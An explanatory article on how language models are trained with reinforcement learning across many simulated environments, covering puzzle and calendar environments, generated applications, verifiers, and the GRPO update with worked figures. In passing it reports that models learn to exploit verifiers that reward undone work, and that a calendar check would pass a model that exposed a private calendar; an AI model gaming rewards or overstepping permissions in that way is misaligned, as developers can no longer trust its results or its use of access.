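# Training language models across thousands of simulated reinforcement learning environments: what they learn and how far it carries over

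## What a training environment for a language model is

A reinforcement learning environment for a language model is a program that gives the model tasks, responds to its actions, and scores the result. Developers use these environments in the later stages of training, after the model has learned to continue text by processing a very large amount of it. In them, the model practises completing tasks such as repairing a code repository or finding a cheap flat on a copy of a rental site. The approach spread after OpenAI trained its model o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, report that demand for coding environments is still high, that office work is growing fast, and that mathematics may be shrinking.

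### Attempt, score, adjustment

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how probable each next token is. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and reinforcement learning changes that rule in a loop. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating environments automatically, describes the simplest case. The model writes several answers to one question, a program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

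Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give the basic form of the update. The weights θ move a small step in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here τ is one attempt, R(τ) is its score between 0 and 1, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a given everything that has happened so far, s. Each term in the sum is the direction in which to change the weights to make one action more likely, and the score scales that change. An attempt that scores 0 adds nothing, while an attempt that scores 1 makes each action it took more probable and the alternatives at that step less probable.

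The same number multiplies every step, so a wrong turn that the model later corrected gets the same weight as the correction. It takes many attempts for the moves that regularly accompany success to be reinforced more than those that merely happened to be there.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a finished solution written by a person or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished solution, but it does need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and attempts that differ in how well they do. Most current work uses some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each of several attempts at a task with their average. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they consider a task worth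 training on.

### The parts of an environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an *environment* as an executable set of rules that fix which actions the model may take, how each action changes the state of the simulated world, what the model sees afterwards, and what signals it receives, such as a score or an error message. A *task* is one problem posed under those rules, with a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test of success. One environment can hold or generate many tasks. A *rollout*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and signals.

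The model usually sees only part of the environment's state, so it has to choose each action from the history of the rollout. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting with incomplete information.

The *verifier* is the part of the environment that checks an attempt and returns the reward. When a program computes the reward, by running a test suite or checking a rule, it is called a *verifiable reward*. Otherwise, a human judges the attempt, or a second language model grades it against a list of criteria.

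People in the field use these words inconsistently. Barber and Denain note that some call a single software container with one task an environment, while others reserve the word for a collection of containers with many tasks. The grader often counts as part of the task. What a claim about "a thousand environments" means therefore depends on how the writer uses the word.

### A single-answer environment: sorting numbers

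In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of small puzzle environments. They described each as a tuple E = (I, P, R), where I is an input template, P is a problem generator and R is a verifier. Their sorting environment is a simple example with all three parts.

The template I is the sentence "Sort the {N} numbers in ascending order: {array}", with two blanks. The generator P is a program that takes a difficulty level d and fills the blanks at random, with longer arrays at higher levels. At a low level it might produce the five numbers 31, 4, 15, 9, 2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The verifier R runs an ordinary sorting program on the same array and compares the result, 2, 4, 9, 15, 31, with the model's answer. The rollout ends after this one prompt and one reply.

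Zeng and colleagues have the model sort numbers without running code so that it practises the reasoning, even though nobody needs a language model for sorting. They compare this to teaching a pupil long multiplication by hand when a calculator would be quicker and more reliable. They also define difficulty levels so that a model that can solve any problem at one level can also solve any problem at the level below. For example, a model that can sort any six numbers can sort any five, because adding a smallest element to the front of the five gives a list of six.

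A verifier can check an answer without a stored solution. Some Sudokus have several valid solutions, and comparing answers with a stored one would mark the others wrong, so the Sudoku verifier checks the rules of the puzzle instead. The generator makes the puzzle by blanking cells in a completed grid, so the environment never has to solve it. The integration environment also creates problems without solving them. Its generator picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

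A generator of this kind removes several difficulties that developers had with fixed problem sets. Fixed sets are expensive to build. According to Zeng and colleagues, one well-known collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems took roughly 138,000 dollars and 127,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time. Their difficulty also stays the same as the model improves, so problems that were once useful become too easy, while the model still fails every attempt at those far beyond its ability. After one small model had plateaued on about 136,000 problems, 3,600 more GPU hours on the same set raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, add that data people write or curate is limited by what people know, and that a single recorded solution path gives no credit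 for other routes to the same result. The most important limitation is that a fixed list of questions doesn't respond to what the model does. A model that is to book meetings or repair software has to learn what to do when a command fails, but practising on real systems is slow and risky, and no one can rerun the same situation exactly. The sorting environment doesn't provide this kind of practice, since its rollout ends with the first reply.

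### A many-step environment: the office calendar

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an interactive environment called the Calendar Gym. The company, which sells training data and environments, built it for OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face for packaging environments in a standard form.

The state is a database with 4 users, 11 calendars, the events on them, and a table of access rules that records who may read or change what. Every session gets its own copy, so a hundred rollouts can run at once without affecting one another, and a reset restores the starting data. The model acts through more than 25 tools based on Google's calendar interface, including ones that list calendars (`calendars_list`), create events (`events_insert`), and add permissions (`acl_insert`). It acts as a particular user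 with that user's rights, so other people's private calendars are hidden and some events appear only as "busy".

Suppose the task is to give Alice write access to Bob's project calendar. In a sensible rollout, the model lists the calendars, reads the access rules on the right one, changes the permission, and reads the rules again to confirm the change. Each result depends on what the model did before. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* uses this dependence to distinguish an environment from a set of tools, where each call is independent of the previous one.

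The final check is a database query that counts the rows in the access table where the calendar is Bob's project calendar, the user is Alice, and the role is writer or owner. The check passes if the count is 1, regardless of the steps the model took, so unusual but valid solutions pass too. But it also passes if the model opened Bob's private calendar to the whole office along the way, and a developer who wants to catch that has to write another query. Hugging Face's documentation page *Calendar Environment* shows that a new task requires only a request in plain language, instructions for the model, an access token, a file of starting data, the verifying queries, and a list of the tools the developer expects the model to use.

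The wording of the request mattered a great deal. In Turing's tests, models succeeded 89% of the time when the task named the calendar by its identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in words. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), from the framework's maintainers, gives the figures as roughly 90% and 40%. Turing was testing its own product, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. When they failed, models took the first calendar that seemed to match, looked up the same item repeatedly, or invented identifiers that did not exist. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments and 23% used the wrong tool.

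A training program can use the same commands for environments as different as a calendar and a sorting puzzle. In OpenEnv, it sends `reset` to begin an episode and `step` to submit an action, and gets back an observation, a numerical reward, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. The environment's code determines the reward, which can be misleading. According to the Agentic AI Foundation post, one OpenEnv maintainer trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that a timeout in the rendering software scored 0, the same as a bad painting. He changed the code to leave those attempts out of the comparison.

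### More attempts, more tasks, more environments

A developer that announces more reinforcement learning can mean any of three different things. Zhang and colleagues wrote their position paper partly because the literature had been using "environment scaling" for all three.

In *trajectory scaling*, a developer collects more attempts at existing tasks. For example, the model tries to give Alice her access ten thousand times instead of a hundred. This makes the policy better at those tasks. *Task scaling* adds goals and starting situations but keeps the rules the same. The model now also moves meetings, resolves double bookings and revokes permissions, with the same tools and the same kind of reply. Only *environment scaling* changes the rules, for example by adding an expense system, or a calendar in which every change of permission needs a manager's approval.

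Zhang and colleagues draw the line between the second and the third from the model's perspective. An environment determines the probability of each next observation and signal, given any history of observations and actions, and a new task doesn't change those probabilities. Two environments are distinct if some way of acting in them produces a different distribution of observations, actions and signals. Otherwise they count as one environment, even if their code differs. By this standard, rewriting a calendar program in another programming language adds nothing, and putting new names and meetings in the same calendar creates new tasks at most.

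This makes the large environment counts in circulation open to dispute. Barber and Denain report that a coding environment often contains just one task, because setting up a repository takes little work, whereas a single imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds. If a model edits a thousand repositories with the same commands, and the same sort of test suite scores each one, people in the industry would count a thousand environments. Under the stricter definition, the repositories are closer to one environment with a thousand tasks, although each behaves a little differently when the model runs it.

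The sorting environment shows why the distinction matters. It can generate unlimited tasks, so a model that trains on it alone can't be held back by a shortage of tasks, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that variety has to come from further environments. Some developers don't need that variety. A company whose product will only work in one calendar system may get most of the benefit from more tasks in that system, as Zhang and colleagues largely concede. Their claim is about models that will encounter unfamiliar rules.

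### How far from training a test lies

Whether a model can cope with unfamiliar rules is a matter for testing, and here too one word, "generalization", covers several things.

The nearest test uses new tasks in a known environment. A developer splits the calendar tasks in two, trains on one part and tests on the other. This checks that the model hasn't merely memorised particular tasks, but the tools, permissions and reply format are still familiar. A harder test moves to a new environment of a familiar kind. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned to shop on Amazon and now has to shop on eBay. The hardest test moves to a different domain, with different tools, states and goals, as when the shopping model has to solve mathematical problems. The paper points out that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning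 generalizes comes from the nearer kinds of test. A model can do well on those and still show no gain, or even a loss, in a distant domain.

It is not always clear which label fits a given test. Liu and colleagues file the Amazon-to-eBay case under "in-domain", though on the stricter definition eBay could well be a separate environment. They train on one of four environments and count the other three as out-of-domain, but two of the four, ALFWorld and SciWorld, are closely related. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and they describe SciWorld as similar manipulation tasks in a laboratory. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their puzzle environments out of training to use as a test. The rules were new to the model, but the same team had designed these puzzles in the same one-question, one-answer format, so the test belongs in the middle. Their six outside benchmarks in mathematics,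 coding and logic are further from the training environments, though not as far as an office calendar would be.

The distance between two environments also has more than one component. Xi and colleagues distinguish the background knowledge an environment requires, the form of its observations, and the actions it permits. WebShop, a simulated online store, requires some knowledge of the world and leaves the model to work out which actions are valid. BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects, requires no such knowledge and lists the valid actions at every step. If a model trains in one and fails in the other, its score alone won't show which difference caused the failure, because they all changed at once.

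## How thousands of environments are built and checked

Each new environment needs a working simulation, tasks that a model can solve, and a verifier that grades attempts correctly. Published collections are built in four ways, each with its own typical fault: people write the environments by hand, a language model writes them as code, a language model simulates the environment, or developers put existing software in a container.

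### Puzzles written by hand

The sorting and Sudoku puzzles described above belong to RLVE-Gym, a suite of 400 environments that Zeng and colleagues wrote themselves, following two principles.

RLVE-Gym uses puzzles for the reasoning they require, not for their answers. Many come from programming competitions, where contestants write a program that turns inputs into outputs. Here, the model gets the input and has to work out the output itself. In one puzzle, from a 2018 Chinese olympiad, the model has to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to N that a simple sorting method can sort with the smallest number of swaps a given formula allows. Even solving this by hand with brute force requires the model to divide the problem into cases, check its work, and go back when a case fails.

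The second principle is to give the environment an advantage over the model. For example, the environment can run programs, so the verifier for the olympiad puzzle runs a contest solution. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding one, as with Sudoku.

The Hamiltonian path environment depends on this second advantage. The model is given a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows, and has to find a route that visits every point exactly once. With 12 points there are about 479 million possible orders, and nobody knows a method that finds such routes quickly in every large graph. The verifier can check a proposed route by looking up just 11 arrows. The generator also avoids searching: it picks a random order of the points, draws the arrows that make this order a valid route, and adds random arrows to hide it. Zeng and colleagues hope that puzzles of this type will eventually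 let developers train models on problems too hard for people to solve, where no one could write a solution to imitate.

The verifiers contain many small decisions. In the Hamiltonian environment, an answer that isn't a list of whole numbers scores −1, and a list that skips or repeats a point scores −0.5. Otherwise the score is

$$R=\left(\frac{x}{N-1}\right)^5$$

where N is the number of points and x is the number of steps that follow a real arrow. A route through six points with four valid steps out of five gets 0.33. The counting puzzle divides the smaller of the true and proposed counts by the larger and raises the result to the tenth power, so an answer of 999 earns 0.99 if the truth is 1,000. That is generous, since a count can be off by one because the reasoning was wrong.

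This method is laborious because someone has to find each puzzle, write its generator, and work out what wrong answers will look like. Interactive applications take even more work, and hand-made collections of them are small. For example, τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has three environments.

### Applications written by a language model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline that generated 1,000 applications with little human input. They started from the names of 100 popular websites and had a language model describe more sites and apps. They kept those built around records that users create, read, update and delete, such as shops and booking systems, and left out news sites and encyclopedias, because a model can make up plausible shoe orders but not a useful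 encyclopedia. Automatic filters removed near-duplicates and limited common categories such as e-commerce.

The pipeline then writes ten tasks for each scenario, which serve as the requirements for software that doesn't exist yet. One task for a shop might be to search for a laptop and add the cheapest result to the cart. The language model uses the tasks to work out which database tables the shop needs, then fills them with sample records, including laptops. Next it specifies the tools, then writes the program behind them. In pilot runs without a specification, programs with more than 30 tools were often inconsistent. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Finally, the model writes a function for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt.

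The pipeline runs each piece of generated code and returns any error message to the model, which gets up to five tries. More than 85% of the databases and programs worked the first time. Using GPT-5 to generate 100 environments cost about 57 dollars.

But a program can start up and still behave wrongly. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. The other found bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5%. Nearly half the bugs were inputs that the code didn't handle, such as an empty field. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the environments instead of GPT-5, 99% of the programs ran, but the inspection found bugs in 89% of the environments. Testing whether a program runs therefore catches crashes and little else. Many of the bugs affect only rare inputs, though, and Wang and colleagues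 recorded an environment error rate of about 4% during training.

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite order, from tools to tasks. It starts with written descriptions of tools and has a language model write the state and the code. It then builds a graph in which an arrow joins two tools if one's output could be an input to the other. Random walks through the graph give sequences of tool calls, which a language model merges and makes harder, for example by adding a step where the agent must total several prices. The model then writes a task that the resulting sequence would solve. The pipeline runs the sequence and stores the final database state as the answer key. An attempt scores 1 if it ends in exactly that state and 0 if it doesn't, whichever tools the agent used.

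This check is strict and takes little compute, but it is less suitable for tasks that only ask for information. In those tasks, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so a model that did nothing would pass.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put more effort into each environment in *ENVFACTORY*. One agent searches the web for documentation of real services that the collection doesn't yet cover, a second writes the database and code, and a third tests the result. The testing agent checks whether the tools match their descriptions, whether they run, whether they return what they should, and whether the database changes correctly afterwards. If a check fails, the testing agent reports where the fault probably lies and the coding agent repairs it. This repeats until every test passes or the repair limit is reached. The last two checks can catch faults in tools that run without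 errors, but only in the cases that the testing agent thinks to test. The process produced 85 environments with 842 tools in total.

### A language model in place of the environment

Developers can also do without the program. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a language model to predict what an environment would return. At each turn it computes

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{\le t})$$

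Here c is the instructions that describe the environment, o and a are all the observations and actions so far, and ô is the predicted next observation. If the agent types a command to list files, the model writes the list that a terminal would probably print. The Qwen Team trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments in seven domains, including terminals, web search, code repositories and Android phones. For the graphical domains, the model works with a text description of the screen.

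The main benefit is control, because the instructions c can specify both the starting state and what should go wrong. In one example from the Qwen Team, the simulated machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, and a large software package should download completely, fail to unpack, and leave the disk showing as full. To reproduce this on a real machine, a developer would have to fill the disk to just the right point. A simulator can also return partial search results on purpose, so that the agent has to search again. And it can stand in for systems that no one could let a model practise on, because the actions are irreversible or the software is private.

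A language model simulating an environment is less consistent than a database because it has to reconstruct the state from the conversation at every turn. If the agent cancelled an order 15 steps ago, the order stays cancelled only if the simulator takes that into account. Cai and colleagues say they use code because a simulator may respond differently to the same action on different occasions. A simulator also needs a language-model call for every step.

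In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated tools in 6,800 environments, which they produced by dividing fields into subfields, tasks, and finally tools. Financial trading, for example, leads to options trading and then to a calculator for option prices. The simulator uses a program to check the form of each call, then a language model to check whether the call makes sense and write the response. They compared the simulator with real code on 161 calls to 20 tools from an existing benchmark, and the two agreed on 151. At that rate, with independent errors, about 60% of tasks with eight calls would run without a mismatch. This estimate is pessimistic because most of the disagreements concerned the order of a tool's checks, such as whether it checks the login or the parameters first.

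The evidence is less clear on whether inconsistency hurts training. Wang and colleagues trained some models in environments simulated by GPT-5 and others in coded versions with the same tasks and tools. The models trained in the coded environments had higher overall scores on all three outside benchmarks. The Qwen Team, by contrast, report gains from simulation beyond those from real environments alone. The two results are compatible, since GPT-5 was a general model following a prompt, while the Qwen Team had trained a simulator for the purpose and used it to create difficulties that real environments seldom produce.

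Many coded environments also contain a simulated person. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, but it sometimes caused the agent to fail by giving it false information or leaving out something it needed. They used another model to identify these rollouts and excluded them from training. Without this step, the reward began to fall late in training. The choice of model to play the customer can also have a large effect on the agent's measured ability. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the same trained agent scored 76.3% with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 90.4% with GPT-5.

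### Real repositories and terminals

Developers can build environments from existing software projects, which already have working code, a history of real problems, and often a test suite. A developer picks a bug that someone has fixed, restores the repository to the version just before the fix, and installs the code and its dependencies in a container, an isolated package that runs the same way on any machine. The task is the original bug report. The verifier runs the project's tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it should now pass, and tests that passed all along should still pass. The developer can check the environment by running the tests on both versions and discarding the bug if the results don't differ as expected. SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, is built this way. A terminal environment is similar, but the container holds files and a command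 line, and a program inspects the files at the end.

Real software behaves consistently and contains complications that nobody would think to invent. Its tests are a weaker basis for grading, because the project's maintainers wrote them to check their own fix, not other people's. If the fix added a function called `parse_date` and the tests call it by that name, a model that solves the problem equally well with `read_date` will fail, even though the bug report never mentioned a name. Wang and colleagues list SWE-Bench, τ²-bench and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena among those whose maintainers later had to correct such grading errors.

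Real systems are also slower and need more computing resources. To record data for their simulator, the Qwen Team used containers, persistent terminal sessions, and virtual machines running Ubuntu, macOS and Android. Cai and colleagues note that when agents use live services, waiting for replies takes up most of an experiment's time.

### Why the counts don't compare

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also generated environments to train its model DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Wang and colleagues, there were thousands of these environments, and the company released neither them nor the pipeline. The table lists this figure alongside the collections described above.

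| Collection | Source | Environments | Tools | Tasks | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE-Gym | Zeng and colleagues | 400 | none | unlimited | reinforcement learning on all 400 |
| Agent World Model | Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 35,062 | 10,000 | reinforcement learning on 526 environments and 3,315 tasks |
| SynthTools | Castellani and colleagues | 6,800 | 73,883 | 79,925 | imitation only |
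| EnvFactory | Xu and colleagues | 85 | 842 | 2,575 conversations | imitation on 1,622, then reinforcement learning on 953 |
| AutoForge | Cai and colleagues | 10 | – | 1,078 | imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Wang and colleagues | thousands | – | – | reinforcement learning |

Castellani and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on SynthTools, the largest collection in the table. They had GPT-OSS-120B attempt the tasks and then trained small models to predict the text of its attempts, so the small models' benchmark gains are evidence about imitation. Wang and colleagues trained on only about half of their environments because of limited computing power.

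What counts as one environment also differs from row to row. An RLVE-Gym environment is one type of puzzle with endless instances and no tools. An Agent World Model environment is a program with a database and ten tasks. A SynthTools environment is a list of 10 to 14 tool descriptions, and the same simulator runs all 6,800 environments.

Several of these papers try to show that their environments differ. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions between any two of their 1,000 programs and almost no overlap in tool names. This rules out copying but doesn't show that a model needs different skills in each program, because nearly all the applications mainly involve finding, adding and changing records. Moving an appointment can require the same sequence of actions in applications for a veterinary clinic and a music school, even if their tool names are entirely different.

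### Checking tasks and verifiers before training

Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand, partly because they had tried having leading language models design them and found the quality unreliable without human help. The instructions were sometimes ambiguous, the generators were slow or produced invalid or repetitive problems, and the verifiers couldn't handle the variety of answers that models gave. The language models were especially poor at inventing puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check, which takes expert knowledge. Zeng and colleagues describe these attempts as preliminary and give no failure rates.

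Later pipelines address the first three problems but mostly avoid the fourth, because their applications store everything in a database and a program can usually check the result without clever design.

*Ambiguous instructions.* Wang and colleagues require every task to name specifics, such as the product or the user. Castellani and colleagues check that each value the agent needs appears either in the task or in an earlier response. These rules make tasks solvable but can make them unlike real requests, which tend to be short and leave things out. Xu and colleagues therefore reintroduce some vagueness. They first sort each tool's inputs into those a person would know, such as a city, and those only the system knows, such as a hotel's identification number. If a booking tool needs that number, the task must also involve a tool that looks it up. A language model then rewrites the request to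 be shorter and less explicit. Turing's calendar results suggest that this makes tasks considerably harder, since success fell by more than half once the request described a calendar in words. A rewritten request may also have two reasonable readings when the verifier accepts only one.

The surest way to check that a task is solvable is to solve it once. AutoForge runs its planned sequence of tools to obtain the answer key, and in SynthTools an agent has to complete each step of a task before the pipeline moves on to the next. Neither check is perfect. For example, if the language model behind AutoForge fills in a wrong argument, the pipeline stores a wrong final state as the right answer.

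Wang and colleagues don't require a successful attempt at each task. Between 24% and 28% of their tasks, depending on the size of the model, went unsolved throughout training, which they present as evidence that the tasks are hard. Some probably are, but they also found that bugs blocked more than a tenth of the tasks in the sample they inspected, and repeated failure alone doesn't show whether a task is hard or broken. They report fewer blocked tasks than in EnvScaler, a similar collection of 191 environments, where the share was 57% or 47%, depending on which of the same two models did the inspection.

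With pass-or-fail scoring, a broken task that can't be solved mostly wastes computing power, because every attempt fails and GRPO has no score differences to learn from. The damage is worse when the verifier gives partial credit or penalties, because attempts can then get different scores, and the model learns from differences that have nothing to do with solving the task.

In Agent World Model, code extracts the changes to the database, and a language model then reads this evidence together with the whole rollout and decides whether the agent succeeded. Two cases show why Wang and colleagues use both code and a language model. In one, an agent tried to create a routine, but the environment malfunctioned and the database looked unchanged. Code alone would have marked this as a failure, although the rollout showed that the agent had achieved what the user wanted. In the other, a misleading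 error led an agent to create a second copy of an event and add a session to the copy. Every later call succeeded, so a judge that read only the rollout could easily have passed the agent, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed.

They also tested how consistent such judges are by having three models grade the same 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1's five verdicts were not unanimous on 9.2% of rollouts, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for the open model Qwen3.5. A comparison with careful human grading would have been more informative, because a judge can agree with itself and still make the same mistake five times.

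Xu and colleagues keep a language model out of the final score. Their reward is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{traj}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

R_traj measures how well the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, R_state measures whether the final database is equivalent to the one the reference solution produces, and P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set their relative importance. The pipeline creates the reference by attempting the task several times, selecting the best attempt, and removing redundant calls. It also marks arguments whose exact value doesn't matter, such as the maximum number of search results. Weighting R_traj and R_state equally worked better than using either alone, but an agent that finds a good solution unlike the reference will still lose some reward.

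A verifier can also err in the other direction and pay for work that the agent hasn't done, which models learn to exploit.

### The market

Little about the trade in environments is public. The best evidence on demand is Barber and Denain's interviews, which record participants' impressions rather than sales figures. Wang and colleagues report that a language model can write a working application for 57 cents. If so, the code itself is unlikely to be worth much, and most of an environment's value presumably lies in realistic tasks and in verifiers that someone has checked.

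## How one model is trained on many environments at once

A developer with hundreds of environments can train a model on them one after another, or mix them so that weight updates draw on all of them throughout training. Zeng and colleagues, for example, mixed theirs.

For each task, a program picks one of the environments at random, with equal probability. The environment generates the task, say a list of seven numbers to sort, and the model attempts it 16 times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The verifier scores each attempt between −1 and +1, and the algorithm turns the 16 scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest. After 128 tasks, the program updates the weights once, using all 2,048 attempts, and the updated model starts on new tasks. With 400 environments,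 at least two thirds are absent from any single update, so they are represented about equally only over many updates. A run took between two and eight days on eight H100 GPUs.

### From scores to an update

GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts in this way, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by DeepSeek. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and credits the model for beating the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of that prediction, so it needs no second network. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory, but developers usually sample far more attempts per task than with PPO, because a score is meaningful only relative to the other attempts at the same task.

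For a group of G attempts with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average.

Suppose the model tries eight times to give Alice access to Bob's calendar and succeeds once. The scores are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ −0.38. If four attempts succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The rarer outcome has the larger effect per attempt. Failures also change the model now, whereas in the basic update described earlier an attempt that scored 0 changed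 nothing.

The training program then adjusts the weights θ to increase the following objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\big(L_{i,t}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

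Here n_i is the length of attempt i in tokens, y_{i,t} is its t-th token, h_{i,t} is the task's prompt and everything else before that token, and L_{i,t} is what the token contributes before the penalty. 𝔼 is an average over tasks and groups of attempts. π_old is the policy that made the attempts, and π_θ is the policy being adjusted, so the ratio ρ starts at 1. A value of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely. Because ρ is multiplied by the advantage, J rises when tokens from good attempts become more likely and tokens from bad attempts less likely.

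The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token in a good attempt has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, raising its probability further adds nothing to J, so one batch of attempts can't change the policy very much. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. D_KL measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

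*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, loosens one of these restraints and removes the other. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. Unlikely tokens therefore become more common only slowly, and in the team's first runs some groups soon consisted of nearly identical answers. The researchers raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8. They also dropped the penalty, because a model that is learning to reason at length has to change a lot from its starting point. Zeng and colleagues adopted both changes.

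### Groups that teach nothing

If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, each score equals the group's mean, so the numerator in the advantage formula is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update.

This gets worse as training goes on. In the ByteDance team's runs, the share of tasks the model solved on every attempt kept growing, so a batch with a fixed number of tasks contained fewer useful ones, and the updates became noisier. Their remedy, *dynamic sampling*, is to sample more tasks than needed, discard those whose attempts all passed or all failed, and continue until the batch is full. They tested it while training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four other changes brought this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest single step. Because dynamic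 sampling was added after the other four changes, it might have given a larger or smaller gain on its own.

Zeng and colleagues call the share of tasks that survive this filter the *effective prompt ratio*. They request 384 tasks at a time to fill a batch of 128, so one round is enough only if at least a third of the tasks survive. *DAPO* plays down the discarded work, because a training program that waits for the slowest attempts has time to generate extra ones anyway. But in *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for business use, a more efficient version of dynamic sampling cut the time per training step by 53%, which suggests that the standard version can slow training considerably.

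A group of attempts is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If attempts are independent, the probability of this is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt and G is the number of attempts in the group. For some of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the minimum success rate is one in 64 attempts. At that rate, only 22% of groups of 16 contain a success, and the program discards the rest. At p = 0.5, nearly every group of 16 is useful.

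*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for medium difficulty. It measures the strength of the learning signal by the expected squared size of the update and shows that, under mild assumptions, this is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. The product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten. But the derivation only subtracts the average score, whereas GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which largely cancels the effect. In GRPO, the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group with mixed results, whether one or four of eight attempts succeeded. Medium difficulty therefore helps GRPO mainly because the program discards fewer groups.

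### Difficulty that rises with the model

Dynamic sampling discards useless tasks only after the model has attempted them. Zeng and colleagues try to avoid generating them by adjusting each environment's difficulty during training.

For each environment, the program stores the lowest and highest difficulty levels in use, ℓ and h, and two counters, a and b. Both levels start at 0, the easiest setting. Each new task gets a level drawn at random between ℓ and h. Counter b tracks the number of attempts at tasks from level h, and counter a tracks how many of those were correct. If b has reached 128 after an update, which takes eight tasks with 16 attempts each, the program calculates the success rate a/b and raises h by one if the rate is at least 90%. It then resets both counters to zero, whether or not h rose. There is no limit on h, but the range from ℓ to h holds at most four levels, so when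 h rises to 4, ℓ rises to 1 and the model no longer gets new tasks from level 0.

In the sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is three at level 0, about eight at level 10, and about 20 at level 20. A model whose window covers levels 7 to 10 sorts lists of six to eight numbers.

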